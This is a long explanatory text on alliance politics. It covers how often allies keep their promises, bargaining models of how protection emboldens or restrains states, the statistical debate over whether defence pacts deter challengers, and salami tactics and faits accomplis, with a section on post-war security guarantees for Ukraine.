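Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, checked what each treaty required. Many treaties apply only to particular adversaries or regions, and many do not oblige anyone to fight. After allowing for these limits, they found that allies kept their promises 74.5 percent of the time. Their data stopped at the Second World War. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended it to 2003, and the overall rate fell to 50 percent. Storm gives their figure for defence alliances as 41 percent.

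A few events may explain much of the decline in alliance reliability after 1945. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* uses updated data and puts the reliability rate at about two thirds over two hundred years. It also finds lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but traces the low rate for those alliances to a small number of closely related cases.

Estimates of how often allies keep their promises also depend on what counts as keeping one. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann code the United States as having fulfilled no alliance commitments since 1945, yet most of its alliances have endured. Storm objects that their method counts a promise as kept only if the ally enters the war, which leaves out military help short of fighting, and that it tests only alliances already faced with a war.

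Even perfect coding would not remove the selection effect, which arises because challengers do not test promises at random. Suppose 100 states have defence treaties. Eighty have allies that would come to their defence with probability 0.9, and twenty have allies that would do so with probability 0.3. Challengers can roughly tell which are which, so they attack only 4 of the eighty and 10 of the twenty. On average, allies then keep 6.6 of the 14 tested promises, or 47 percent, although they would have kept 78 if all 100 had been tested.

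The simplified model of Battiston and colleagues is an extreme case of this. A attacks only when it knows that C will stay out, so C is never seen defending anyone, however many attacks it has prevented. Trager's example has the opposite bias. B risks war only after an honest promise of support, so C keeps its word in every war that occurs, even if most Cs would never have fought. Without knowing how challengers and protected states decide when to risk war, nobody can say whether a rate of 50 or 75 percent overstates or understates how often untested promises would have been kept.

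### Guarantees for Ukraine

In early December 2026, Ukraine, the United States and European governments were negotiating guarantees against another Russian attack after the present war ends. Here Russia is A, Ukraine is B, and C is a group of states that have not settled what each would do.

Washington has proposed an arrangement modelled on Article 5, NATO's collective defence clause, which obliges members to assist an ally under attack but lets each decide whether to use force. According to Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026), American negotiators have privately ruled out troops and bases. They have not specified what the United States would commit to, and President Zelensky has said he wants the commitments in writing. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said on 2 December that the United States would take part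 but, as UNN's *Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026) notes, did not say how.

Vague wording keeps *a* low because a guarantor can stay out and deny breaking its promise. Ukraine's ambassador to NATO, Alyona Hetmanchuk, wants a legally binding treaty with procedures for responding to an attack. She also wants an integrated command, joint war plans, regular exercises, and equipment and units in Ukraine before any attack. These measures would raise *d* and make it quicker and easier for the guarantors to join.

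h.ua's *Європейські союзники НАТО вимагають конкретизувати гарантії безпеки для України* (2026), which reports her demands, also quotes the fears of six NATO diplomats. If Russia attacked again and the response to a vague guarantee were weak, they think, confidence in Article 5 itself would suffer. That is a reason not to sign a guarantee one might break, but it would also make a signed guarantee more costly to abandon.

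European leaders have gone further than Washington. UNITED24 Media's *European Leaders Back Multinational Force and Binding Security Guarantees for Ukraine* reports that Germany, France and the United Kingdom back legally binding guarantees and a multinational force after a ceasefire. They have not yet set out in law which countries would send troops or how the troops would respond to a violation. According to enikos.gr's *Ζελένσκι* (2026), Zelensky said on 30 November that American and European officials had jointly confirmed specific options, but he still had to discuss them with President Trump and Congress.

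Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has said that any guarantee must also be acceptable to Russia. A guarantee that raises q worsens the terms A can expect in every later dispute, so Russia has most reason to oppose the provisions that would make a guarantee to Ukraine believable. It has called foreign troops in Ukraine a "legitimate target". One American official told the Kyiv Independent that Putin seemed more willing in private to consider an arrangement like Article 5. He may want a settlement, or he may doubt that such a guarantee would bring anyone to Ukraine's defence.

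## When protection makes the protected side bolder

Political scientists use "emboldening" for two different effects of C's protection. The first is that B may demand more or concede less because its odds in a fight have improved. The second is that the dispute may become more likely to end in war.

### Larger demands and greater risk

Because of neutrality, better odds for B change only the terms in the simple take-it-or-leave-it game. For the risk of war to change, C's help has to alter what the two sides lose by fighting. Suppose that C, if it joins, adds e to A's cost of war, perhaps through sanctions, and takes s off B's cost, perhaps by paying for ammunition. The lower end of the bargaining range falls by an extra qe and the upper end by an extra qs, so the width becomes

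cA + cB + q(e − s).

If only B knows its own cost, which can lie anywhere between 0 and K, and A makes a single demand, the probability of war is

1/2 − [cA + q(e − s)]/(2K).

With K = 0.2, cA = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the risk is 25 percent when e and s are both zero. If C's help takes 0.04 off B's cost, the risk rises to 30 percent. If it adds 0.04 to A's cost instead, the risk falls to 20 percent.

The difference is easiest to see when B makes the demand and only A knows its own cost of fighting. In one example, B's cost is 0.1 and A's lies anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If C's help changes only the odds, B asks for 0.65 of the good and runs a 25 percent risk of war. If C's help also makes war less costly for B, B asks for 0.66 and the risk is 30 percent. If it instead makes war more costly for A, B still asks for 0.66, but the risk is 20 percent. Someone who saw only B's larger demand could not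 tell whether war had become more or less likely.

The 30 percent case is an example of moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the losses. *Evidence of Moral Hazard in Military Alliances* (Benson 2012) looks for it in data on alliances and conflict. Benson's theory predicts that leaders will bargain more aggressively when they expect a defender to help them if talks fail. But aggressive bargaining is weak evidence that the help made war more likely, since better odds of winning would also lead a side to bargain more aggressively.

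When both sides are fully informed, C's help can close the bargaining range only if q(s − e) is larger than cA + cB. In the base example, where each side's cost is 0.1, q is 0.5 and e is zero, s would have to exceed 0.4. That is four times B's cost of war, so C would be rewarding B for fighting as well as covering its cost. Even if C were certain to cover B's entire cost, the range would still be as wide as cA.

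Moral hazard alone therefore does not explain why informed parties who can keep a bargain would go to war. In *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013) accept a similar criticism by Rauchhaus, that studies blaming moral hazard for a war often fail to explain why the adversary did not back down.

### Leaving the promise vague

C can limit B's boldness by leaving some doubt about whether it will intervene. Suppose everyone is informed, A holds 0.4 of the good, and C's help lowers A's chance of winning by 0.4 and B's cost of fighting by 0.04. A will attack if q, the probability that C intervenes, is below 0.25. If q is above 0.68, B would rather fight than keep its 0.6. Between those values, neither side has a reason to disturb the existing division.

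Benson's *Constructing International Security* examines the claim that ambiguous promises of protection can keep the peace. As Meirowitz and colleagues summarise his work, many alliances seem intentionally ambiguous, which gives junior partners less reason to provoke a conflict that might draw in the alliance. The usual view is that vague promises cause wars, and Benson gives Britain's conduct in July 1914 as the best-known example. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, would not promise Germany neutrality, but he also would not guarantee France and Russia's security beyond Britain's existing loose arrangements.

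How vague the promise should be depends on the parties. Benson (2012) argues in *A Theory of Commitment Design* that defenders choose among types of commitment according to several factors, including the countries' relative capabilities. In the example, if C were strong enough to lower A's chance by 0.5, the safe probabilities would run from 0.20 to 0.56, so a stronger protector would have to sound less certain.

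The protected state may prefer a firm promise to a vague one. Benson and colleagues describe a theory by Glenn Snyder in which allies bargain over the wording of their treaty. A state that mainly fears being dragged into its partner's war presses for flexible terms, while one that mainly fears abandonment wants firm ones. The side with better alternatives to the alliance has more influence over the wording.

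Ambiguity also works only if A and B interpret it in much the same way. If A puts the chance of intervention at 0.2 and B puts it at 0.7, A will insist on at least 0.42 of the good and B will concede at most 0.39, so no division satisfies both. If they shared either estimate, a deal would be possible.

### Using boldness to deter

Benson and colleagues argue that a protector may want its ally to be bold. They compare an alliance to an insurance policy that covers war. Some treaties specify the help each side must send. In 1656 Brandenburg promised France 2,400 men and 600 horses if France came under attack, and France promised 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery in return. Like insured drivers, protected states may take less care, but a challenger who expects this may decide to leave them alone.

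In the basic model, aid reduces B's loss from war without changing the odds of winning. A either threatens B or leaves it alone. If A threatens B, A cannot back down, and B must either give up a fixed part of what it holds or fight.

Suppose B holds the whole good and A can demand half of it. A would win a war with probability 0.2 at a cost of 0.3, so it would lose 0.1 on average by fighting. Only B knows its own cost of fighting, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

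| C's promised aid | Chance that B would resist | A's expected gain from threatening | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.14 | 60% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 0.02 | 80% |
| 0.12 | 84% | −0.004 | 0 |

Aid of 0.10 makes war more likely, but with slightly more aid, A no longer finds the threat worthwhile, so there is no war and C pays nothing.

Aid of this kind cannot deter A if A would gain by fighting. If A's chance of winning is 0.4, it gains 0.1 on average even when B is sure to resist. Aid of 0.10 then raises the risk of war from 20 to 40 percent. In each of the additional wars, B and C together lose more than B would have lost by yielding. Benson and colleagues conclude that two states in this position would not sign such a treaty.

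Benson and colleagues use a mixed case, in which an alliance makes only one partner safe, to interpret the Franco-Russian alliance of 1893. Russia believed that even a nominal alliance would deter Germany from attacking Russia, but neither partner thought an alliance would protect France too. Russia also feared that its support might lead to a war over Alsace-Lorraine. It nevertheless promised 700,000 to 800,000 troops, about half its fighting force, for a war with Germany. In the model, the partner that the alliance makes safe promises real help to the one still in danger in exchange for that safety. This would explain why the terms favoured France even though France seemed to need the alliance more. The explanation is plausible, but Benson and colleagues fitted it to a single case whose outcome they already knew.

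The deterrent effect also depends heavily on A having only one possible demand. If A could choose how much to demand in the table's example, it would ask for 0.30 without the aid and run a 20 percent risk of war. With aid of 0.12, A would still make the threat, but it would lower its demand to 0.24 and the risk of war would rise to 32 percent.

The argument also depends on the rule that A cannot withdraw. If A could withdraw, it would do so whenever B resisted, because it would lose by fighting. B would know this and never yield, with or without aid. The argument therefore fits best when the challenger has one indivisible demand and has made it too publicly to retreat.

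Help can also change the odds of winning. Benson and colleagues show that two states may then gain from an alliance even if they cannot deter the challenger, provided that the helper loses less by raising its partner's chance of winning than the partner gains from the increase.

### When the protected side can arm

Expecting help in a war can also change how B prepares for one. In the arming model by Meirowitz and colleagues, A does not know whether B has armed. A can make a generous offer, which B will accept even if it has armed, or a low offer, which B will accept only if it has not. War occurs when A makes the low offer and B has armed.

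In equilibrium, B arms only some of the time. If B always armed, A would always be generous, and B would have wasted its money. If B never armed, A would always offer little, and B would gain by arming. Each side's behaviour is therefore unpredictable to the other.

Let g be the cost of arming and G the amount by which arming raises what B can expect from a war. Let D be the share of the good that a war against an armed B would destroy. If g is smaller than G, then:

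- B arms with probability G/(D + G).
- A makes the low offer with probability g/G.
- The risk of war is the product of the two, g/(D + G).

For example, suppose that if B is armed, a war leaves 0.75 of the good and B wins it with probability 0.4. If B is unarmed, a war leaves 0.8 and B wins with probability 0.25. War is then worth 0.3 to an armed B, before subtracting the 0.07 cost of arming, and 0.2 to an unarmed B.

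| What both sides expect from C | B arms | A makes the low offer | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29% | 70% | 20% |
| Aid that saves another 0.1 of the good in any war | 43% | 61% | 26% |
| Help that raises an armed B's chance of winning to 0.48 | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| A subsidy that halves the cost of arming | 29% | 35% | 10% |

Aid that only makes war less destructive raises the risk of war because A has less to lose if B refuses an offer. A therefore keeps making low offers even when B is more likely to have armed. There are good reasons to send relief to the victims of a war, but it may make wars more common if the disputants count on it.

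Helping an armed B fight better lowers the risk of war. B arms more often, but A's greater reluctance to make a low offer outweighs this. Military advisers might have this effect, since they are more useful to a well-equipped force. Help that mainly benefits an unarmed B raises the risk of war. For example, increasing an unarmed B's chance of winning from 25 to 27.5 percent would raise the risk from 20 to 21 percent.

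Subsidizing arms lowers the risk of war, while an embargo that raised the cost of arming from 0.07 to 0.09 would increase it to 26 percent. A weak embargo may therefore be worse than none, although one that pushed the cost above 0.1 would prevent war because B would stop arming altogether. Meirowitz and colleagues suggest that discounted American arms sales to Taiwan could promote peace, but they do not test the idea.

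Meirowitz and colleagues' conclusion about subsidies should be treated with caution, because it depends on A noticing the subsidy and adjusting its offers. If A still made the low offer 70 percent of the time after the cost of arming had halved, B would always arm, and the risk of war would be 70 percent. They stress that their results apply only to interventions that the disputants anticipate. Their model makes B choose between full armament and none. When they allowed intermediate levels of arming, the results remained the same if costs and benefits rose in proportion to arming, and also in numerical tests of one family of more complicated cases.

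C can also lower the risk by inspecting B's forces and publishing the findings. In the example, inspections that succeed 35 percent of the time would cut the risk of war from 20 to 10 percent, and a success rate of 70 percent would eliminate it. C would not need to favour either side in the fight, although A would benefit from the information and B's expected payoff would stay the same.

### When the protector urges restraint

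C can influence B by advising it to settle, as well as through the help it might give. Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014), in *To Concede or to Resist?*, model a crisis with a challenger, a target and the target's ally. The alliance affects both what the challenger demands and how the target responds. If the target values the alliance highly, its ally's advice to settle can persuade it to concede without further escalation.

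Fang and colleagues report statistical evidence for this restraining effect and conclude that allies can both deter challengers and restrain their own partners. But frequent concessions by allied targets are not enough to show restraint, because challengers may also demand less of them, as in Yuen's model.

C's pressure raises B's cost of war. In the earlier case, A makes the demand, only B knows its cost of war, and the risk of war is 25 percent. Suppose that fighting against C's advice would cost B 0.03 in future support, while C remains as likely as before to help in this war. The risk then falls to 17.5 percent. But because A knows that C will press B to settle, it raises its demand from 0.45 to 0.465, which leaves B with less if it settles.

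C can restrain B in this way only if C wants a settlement and B values the alliance more than what it hopes to gain by ignoring C's advice. B must also believe that C would withdraw its support if B defied it. That is hard to believe when C has a large stake in B's survival, because C would probably join the war anyway.

Even successful restraint may only postpone a war if the concession leaves B weaker when A makes its next demand. In September 1938, Britain and France told Czechoslovakia, France's treaty ally, that they would not fight for it if it refused to give up the Sudetenland. The Czechoslovak government gave way and lost its border fortifications along with the territory. Less than six months later, German troops occupied Prague.

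## Statistics on whether defence commitments deter challengers

To test whether defence commitments usually protect the states that hold them, political scientists compare thousands of pairs of states, some with a commitment in place and some without. A single failure, such as the loss of the Sudetenland despite France's treaty with Czechoslovakia, cannot answer that question.

In the standard design, each observation is an ordered pair of states in one year. Germany and France in 1900 give two observations, one with Germany as the possible challenger and one with France in that role. Researchers record whether the possible challenger started a militarized dispute with the other state, meaning it threatened, displayed or used force. They also record whether the other state had an ally whose treaty covered such an attack. A statistical model estimates how much the treaty changes the chance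 of a dispute, after allowing for distance, relative strength, whether both states are democracies, and other factors.

Disputes are rare in data of this kind. Benson, in *Unpacking Alliances* (2011), estimates the chance of a dispute at 0.63 percent a year when the target has no alliance. Treaties that cut this risk by a fifth would prevent about one dispute a year for every 800 pairs of states.

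States in danger have the most reason to seek allies, so defence pacts can look harmful even when they reduce risk. Suppose that 100 states each face a 4 percent chance of a dispute every year, while another 900 each face a 0.5 percent chance. Eighty of the endangered states and 90 of the others sign defence pacts, and each pact cuts its holder's risk by a quarter. States with pacts would then have disputes at a rate of 1.6 percent a year, compared with 0.6 percent for states without them, and a simple comparison would suggest that pacts nearly triple the risk.

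Researchers could correct for this if they could measure the danger each state was in. They have reasonable measures of strength and distance, but Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, points out that a challenger's intentions are much harder to observe. The error can also make pacts look more effective than they are, because a pact against a neighbour that never meant to attack will appear to have worked.

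### Evidence from crises

In the 1980s, Huth and Russett compared immediate deterrence crises in which the challenger backed down with those in which it attacked. According to Gartzke and Kagotani's *Being There* (2017), Huth and Russett found that the defender's overall military strength made no difference to whether deterrence succeeded. Forces close to the dispute seemed to matter more.

The list of cases became as controversial as the findings. Lebow and Stein accepted only 10 of the 58. To call a case a success, a researcher has to decide that A really meant to attack, and wasn't only posturing, and that C's warning changed its mind. Governments rarely leave a clear record of the attacks they decided against, so scholars can apply the same definition carefully and still disagree. Statistics are also of little use with only 10 cases, since reclassifying one would change the success rate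 by ten percentage points.

Even when researchers agree on which crises to count, the selection effect can distort success rates in crises, just as it distorts the record of kept promises. Suppose 100 states have firm promises of protection and 100 have doubtful ones. Only 10 challengers test the firm promises. They are the most determined, so 8 of them attack and 2 back down. Fifty challengers test the doubtful promises, and 20 of them attack while 30 back down. Firm promises therefore succeed in 20 percent of crises and doubtful ones in 60 percent, even though the states with firm promises suffered 8 attacks and the others 20.

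### Different promises, different results

Leeds's *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003) covers ordinary years as well as crises from 1816 to 1944 and classifies treaties by what their members promise. She found that A was less likely to start a dispute with B if B had a defensive pact. A was more likely to start one if it had an offensive pact, in which an ally promises to help it attack, or a neutrality pact, in which an outside power promises to stay out. A defensive pact for B should raise q and a neutrality pact for A should lower it, so both results suggest that challengers consider who might join.

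Johnson and Leeds extended the analysis to 2001. *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), Rice University's announcement of their work, reports that states with defence pacts were less likely to be attacked. Campbell puts the reduction at 20 percent. Johnson and Leeds also found that these states were no more likely to attack others.

That second finding is evidence against one form of emboldening, in which protected states start fights because they expect help. But a protected state can also become bolder by refusing concessions, and if the other side then turns to military force, the protected state appears in the data as the target. Fang and colleagues found that allies sometimes restrain their partners, so the average effect could also be zero because some members grew bolder while others were held back by their allies.

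Benson objected that the labels "offensive" and "defensive" each covered very different promises. The data set that Leeds used counts a pact as offensive if its members may use force before anyone attacks them. Three examples show how much this takes in:

- In the Pact of Steel of 1939, Germany and Italy promised to support each other in any war.
- In 1832, Britain and France threatened to expel Dutch troops from Belgium unless the Netherlands withdrew them.
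- In 1856, Austria, Britain and France undertook to protect the settlement that had ended the Crimean War, if necessary by striking first.

Before 1945, these three agreements accounted for 39 percent of the observations with offensive alliances and 60 percent of the disputes that states with such alliances started.

Benson therefore reclassified the treaties by what the allies wanted and what would oblige them to fight, then applied the new categories to 172,196 observations from 1816 to 2000. In the table, allies made the first two kinds of promise to the possible challenger and the other three to the possible target.

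| What the ally promises | Number of commitments | Change in the chance of a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Help in any war, including one its partner starts | 33 | +249% |
| Help if the adversary refuses a stated demand | 19 | No clear change |
| Help in keeping what the partner has, with striking first allowed | 64 | +25% |
| Help only if the partner is attacked | 139 | −18% |
| Help that the ally has some discretion to withhold | 64 | No clear change |

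The 18 percent reduction is a drop in the yearly chance of a dispute from 0.63 to 0.52 percent. Benson's standard error implies a range of about 3 to 29 percent for the reduction, so the effect could be trivial or fairly large. The estimate also depended on whether he controlled for the distance between the two states and the similarity of their foreign policies.

The evidence on pacts that permit striking first is hard to interpret. Benson suggests that they may provoke an adversary to attack sooner, but also that states may sign them as a last resort when they already expect a war. Britain's agreement with Poland of 25 August 1939 is one of these pacts. Germany invaded a week later, but the timing does not show that the agreement caused the invasion.

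The same doubt applies to the 249 percent increase, because a government planning a war has good reason to find a partner who will join whatever the cause. The second row of the table is based on only 35 observations, too few to show that such promises are harmless.

Benson next separated violent disputes from those in which the challenger used no violence. The only arrangement that clearly reduced violent attacks was a major power's promise to help a minor power if the minor power was attacked. It cut the minor power's yearly risk of a violent attack by 39 percent, from 0.51 to 0.31 percent. Major powers whose pact with another major power permitted a first strike were 174 percent more likely to suffer a violent attack than those without an alliance.

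Promises with an escape clause also gave minor powers some protection. Their odds of facing a non-violent dispute were about 35 percent lower, but their risk of a violent one hardly changed. This offers limited support for the idea that a vague promise can deter. It may discourage threats and shows of force without deterring a determined attacker.

### How a crude measure hides an effect

Many studies record only whether a state has an alliance. When Benson combined the last three rows of the table into one yes-or-no measure, he could no longer detect a deterrent effect. The combined estimate was a 7 percent reduction in the odds of a dispute, with a margin from about a 20 percent reduction to a 7 percent increase.

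The pacts had no clear overall effect on the risk of a challenge because the effects of different types partly offset each other. Promises to help only after an attack, which accounted for most of the observations, reduced the risk. Pacts that permitted a first strike raised it, and those with escape clauses had little effect. The average of the three estimates, weighted by number of observations, is a reduction of about 10 percent, which is too small for the data to distinguish from zero.

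The deterrent effect of Leeds's defensive category was statistically significant in the earlier period, but it also disappeared when Benson extended the data to 2000. Leeds's result for offensive pacts depended on very few cases. It was no longer significant when Benson removed the 215 most influential of 69,730 observations. This is a severe test, since the most influential observations in such data tend to be the rare disputes. Still, Benson's estimates for unlimited promises of support and for promises to help only after an attack remained significant after the removal of 300 observations from the same period.

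A yes-or-no measure also counts every ally as 1, whoever it is. Rice News' *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) reports on research by Johnson, Leeds and Ahra Wu that took allies' strength and foreign-policy positions into account. In the model, a stronger ally has a larger d, and one whose foreign policy is close to B's probably has a larger stake, v, in B's survival.

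### Before and after signing

Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, studied what happens when a state gains an alliance. Each of their observations covers ten years and records whether an alliance formed in the fifth year and how often conflict occurred before and after. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* concludes from their evidence that alliances do not prevent war.

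Comparing a state with its own past controls for anything that stays the same, such as a dangerous location, but not for a growing threat. Suppose B's risk of a dispute is 2 percent a year, and a neighbour's rearmament would raise it to 4 percent. If B signs a pact and the risk rises only to 3 percent, disputes become 50 percent more frequent even though the pact prevents a quarter of those that would otherwise have occurred. If B instead signs after a few unusually violent years, the comparison can make the pact look more effective than it is, because conflict would probably have subsided anyway.

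Leeds and Johnson (2017) replied in *Theory, data, and deterrence* that their deterrence result survived many of the changes in design. They thought the change that overturned it might suit a test of the "steps to war" argument but was the wrong way to test deterrence. According to Benson's summary of the "steps to war" argument, an alliance may calm one dispute but often leads adversaries to form their own alliances, which adds to uncertainty and to the forces on both sides.

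Leeds and Johnson noted that the two views may be compatible. For instance, signing a pact might raise tensions for several years, but the pact might still discourage attacks once the adversary has adjusted to it. A study of new alliances and a study of all existing ones could then reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong.

Morrow (2017), in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, used a formal model to work out when alliances should provoke conflict and when they should deter it. The model implied that studies in both camps had included cases they should have left out. He then reanalysed both sets of data and found evidence that alliances provoke conflict only when the two sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter it when they do.

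One possible reason is that old enemies already know they are enemies, so a challenger mainly learns from the pact that its target may get help. Where there has been no quarrel, the pact may be the first sign that B and C regard A as a threat. If Morrow is right, researchers could find deterrence in one sample and provocation in another simply because the samples contain different proportions of old rivals. He calls the evidence only suggestive, though, and earlier alliances may have influenced past conflict, which is therefore not an independent measure.

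### Troops on an ally's soil and troops nearby

Treaties change slowly, but the United States adjusts its deployments every year. In a draft paper with 1,130 observations, Gartzke and Kagotani used these changes to study 45 American allies between 1950 and 2001. For each ally in each year, they calculated the share of its rivals that started a dispute with it.

One measure of American commitment to an ally compares growth in spending on US military personnel stationed there with growth in the federal budget, rather than simply counting soldiers. The rationale is that what a government pays for when money is short shows its priorities. The same method, applied to forces elsewhere, gives more weight to those closer to the ally.

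When personnel spending in an ally grew 100 percentage points faster than the budget, the odds of a dispute were about 9 percent lower. As this measure rose across a very wide range, the predicted share of rivals starting disputes fell from 0.25 to 0.09. Nearby forces had the opposite effect, raising the predicted share from 0.13 at their lowest value to 0.65 at their highest. A more typical increase in nearby forces, of one standard deviation, raised the odds of a dispute by about 21 percent.

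Gartzke and Kagotani argue that forces stationed nearby tend to give the two disputants different expectations. B counts on their help, while A takes their absence from B's territory as a sign that C may stay out. qB is then higher than qA. With the base example's costs and d = 0.4, no division would satisfy both disputants if the gap between them were more than 0.5.

The effect of troops on an ally's own soil was no longer statistically significant when Gartzke and Kagotani compared each ally only with itself at other times, although the effect of nearby forces remained. They consider this stricter test unnecessary because few allies had a baseline that differed significantly from the rest. But without it, the estimate partly compares different countries, and those that host American troops differ from those that don't in many other ways.

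The United States may also send forces to a region because it expects trouble there, which would make nearby forces look provocative. Gartzke and Kagotani looked for evidence that past failures of deterrence led to larger deployments, and found none. They studied only rivals, so as not to credit deterrence with peace between states that had no quarrel. But they identified rivals by the disputes that had occurred, so an ally protected so effectively that nobody ever challenged it had no rivals and dropped out of the sample.

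### Modelling the decision to ally

Campbell tried to account for selection by modelling whether B has a defence pact jointly with whether A starts a dispute with B. He needed a variable that makes a pact more likely but does not otherwise affect the risk of attack, so that he could separate the effect of the pact from the danger that led B to sign it.

He chose B's infant mortality rate and its year-to-year change. He reasoned that a government under pressure to provide public services may look for allies so that it can spend less on its own defence. Poverty and civil war could link infant mortality to the risk of attack in other ways, so he allowed for both.

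His data cover 1816 to 2000 and come largely from Johnson and Leeds. Once he modelled the decision to ally, the deterrent effect of alliances disappeared (the estimate was −0.016, with a 95 percent interval from −0.053 to 0.016). He tried 19 versions of the model, each making a different assumption about how the unobserved causes of alliances and disputes are related. Only one version showed deterrence, and the others showed either no effect or provocation.

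Campbell's estimate and Johnson and Leeds's are on different scales, although Campbell contrasts them as reductions of 1.6 percent and 20 percent. He defines his estimate as a difference between two probabilities, so it is a fall of 1.6 percentage points. If the yearly risk is close to Benson's 0.63 percent, a 20 percent cut would be a fall of only 0.13 percentage points. Both that fall and the complete elimination of disputes are well inside Campbell's interval. His result is evidence that the effect is hard to isolate, but it doesn't show whether the effect is large or small.

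The choice of infant mortality is also open to question, because it fell enormously over the two centuries in the data, while alliances became more common and world politics changed in many other ways that could have affected the risk of attack. Campbell reports that his model predicts disputes better than Johnson and Leeds's does, but he also changed the other variables, so the improvement may not come from his treatment of alliances. Choi made another attempt to resolve the debate in 2025.

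### From treaties to q

All these studies compare states that have a commitment with states that lack one, but a challenger can expect intervention even where there is no treaty. The United States had no defence treaty with South Korea when it intervened in 1950. In the earlier example, C's promise raised q from 0.4 to 0.5, so a comparison of allied and unallied states would measure only the effect of that 0.1 increase. Treaties could therefore have a small effect on disputes even if the expectation of intervention has a large one.

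The data also cannot separate how likely help is from how useful it would be, since the bargaining range depends only on the product of the two, qd. Benson's 39 percent reduction for minor powers with major-power protectors suggests that a major power's promise makes fighting less attractive to challengers. They may think a major power is more likely to come, or that its help would be more useful if it did.

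Gartzke and Kagotani's comparison of American presidents is evidence that q varies while treaties stay the same. The odds of a challenge to an American ally were about 30 percent higher under Democratic presidents, and they thought this might be because adversaries expected Democrats to respond less forcefully. A measure of treaties alone would miss this difference, since a treaty's text doesn't change with the president. However, only five Democrats held office in those years, so the events of their terms may explain the pattern just as well as their party does.

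Dispute counts also leave out the terms of peace. If A demands territory and B gives it up before anyone threatens force, the data show no dispute that year, just as they would if A had made no demand. The bargaining model predicts that a higher q will improve B's terms in such settlements, but dispute counts cannot test this.

A state cannot tell from an average effect how far to trust its own defence treaty. An 18 percent fall in disputes could mean that treaties completely dissuaded 18 of every 100 would-be challengers and had no effect on the other 82, or that they made every challenger somewhat more cautious. In the first case, a state facing one of the 82 would gain nothing from its treaty until fighting began.

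## Limited aims and quick seizures meant to keep outsiders out

A treaty may discourage a challenger from attacking openly without making it give up its claim to the land. The challenger can instead try to take so little, or take it so fast, that the outside power decides not to intervene.

Werner's *Deterring Intervention* (2000) models how an attacker chooses its aims when an outsider might join the conflict. The outsider weighs what it would lose by joining against what it would lose by staying out. The attacker controls the second loss through its demands, so it reduces them until joining is no longer worthwhile for the outsider.

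C's decision rule can include the size of A's aims. If A tries to take only a fraction z of the good, C joins if

d·v·z + a ≥ k

In the earlier example, with d = 0.4, v = 0.5, a = 0.05 and k anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the probability that C joins, q, is 0.5 if A tries to seize the whole good. If A tries to seize only three tenths of it, C joins only if k is at most 0.11, and q falls to 0.22. If the seizure is so ambiguous that C can deny having broken any promise, a drops to zero and q falls to 0.12.

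C's promise matters more when the stakes are small. It accounts for a fifth of q when A wants everything and almost half when A wants three tenths. A challenger with small aims therefore gains a lot by keeping its move ambiguous.

### When a smaller aim pays

The smaller aim can be worse for A even if it lowers q. Suppose fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.1 however much A tries to take. With p = 0.6, trying for everything is worth 0.3 to A on average, while trying for three tenths is worth only about 0.05.

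Limiting its aims helps A if A knows roughly how much it can try to take before C joins. Suppose A knows that k is 0.15, so C will join against it if A tries to take half of the good or more. A can expect only 0.1 if it tries to take everything, because C joins, but nearly 0.2 if it tries to take slightly less than half, because C stays out.

If k were 0.1, C would tolerate the loss of no more than a quarter, and A would do better to try for everything and fight both opponents. If k were above 0.25, C would never join, and A would have no reason to hold back. So in this example, A limits its aims when the protector's resolve is moderate.

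The rule also assumes that C's loss is proportional to how much territory A takes from B. This assumption can fail, because C may care mostly about a harbour or a mountain pass that makes up a tiny part of B's territory.

### One slice at a time

Schelling called a series of small encroachments "salami tactics". In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he compared them to the behaviour of a child told not to go in the water. The child dips its feet in, then stands up, then wades, and the parent never sees a big enough change to make a scene.

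Suppose A takes the good in ten equal slices, each too ambiguous to count as a breach. If C considers each slice separately, it will fight over one only if its cost k is at most 0.02, which has a 4 percent chance. If k is higher, C will let all ten go. If A had instead tried to take the whole good at once, there was a 40 percent chance that C would have fought to save it, even without a promise.

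C can avoid this by treating the first slice as the start of a campaign, but it then has to fight over something trivial because it predicts more seizures will follow. Schelling thought that West Berlin was safe partly because it was so small that the Western powers could not overlook even minor encroachments.

Challengers can also probe repeatedly without taking anything. One example in War on the Rocks is the probing of South Korea's alliance with the United States, where each probe is designed to stay below the level at which the allies would retaliate.

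### What speed adds

A fait accompli is a seizure so quick that others must either accept the loss or start a fight to reverse it. *Salami Tactics* (2021) explains that once the seizing side's troops are in place, the other side knows that reversing the seizure would leave it worse off than accepting it, and that it would be responsible for any resulting war. The article quotes Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing: "The former defender is now the potential challenger."

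A quick seizure changes d and k in the rule. Suppose A has dug in on the three tenths it seized by the time C can act. C's help then lowers A's chance by only 0.2, and dislodging A costs C an extra 0.05. The probability that C joins falls from 0.22 to 0.06, or to zero if the seizure was ambiguous.

Tarar (2016), in *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli*, modelled the tactic formally. According to War on the Rocks, he attributes it to a commitment problem. The base example can show one way such a problem might arise. Suppose nobody expects C to help, A and B each hold half of the good, and A can grab 0.05 before B can react. B expects only 0.3 from a full fight, so it will not start one to recover the 0.05.

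B could try to prevent the seizure by conceding the 0.05 in advance. But A could then seize another 0.05 and cannot credibly promise not to. B has no reason to fight until its share falls below 0.3.

If B could count on C with q = 0.5 and d = 0.4 even in a war to recover lost land, fighting would be worth 0.5 to B, and B would resist the first grab. A therefore gains a great deal if C blames B for such a war.

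### How states have taken land

Altman (2017), in *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 publicly declared threats that led a state to hand over territory.

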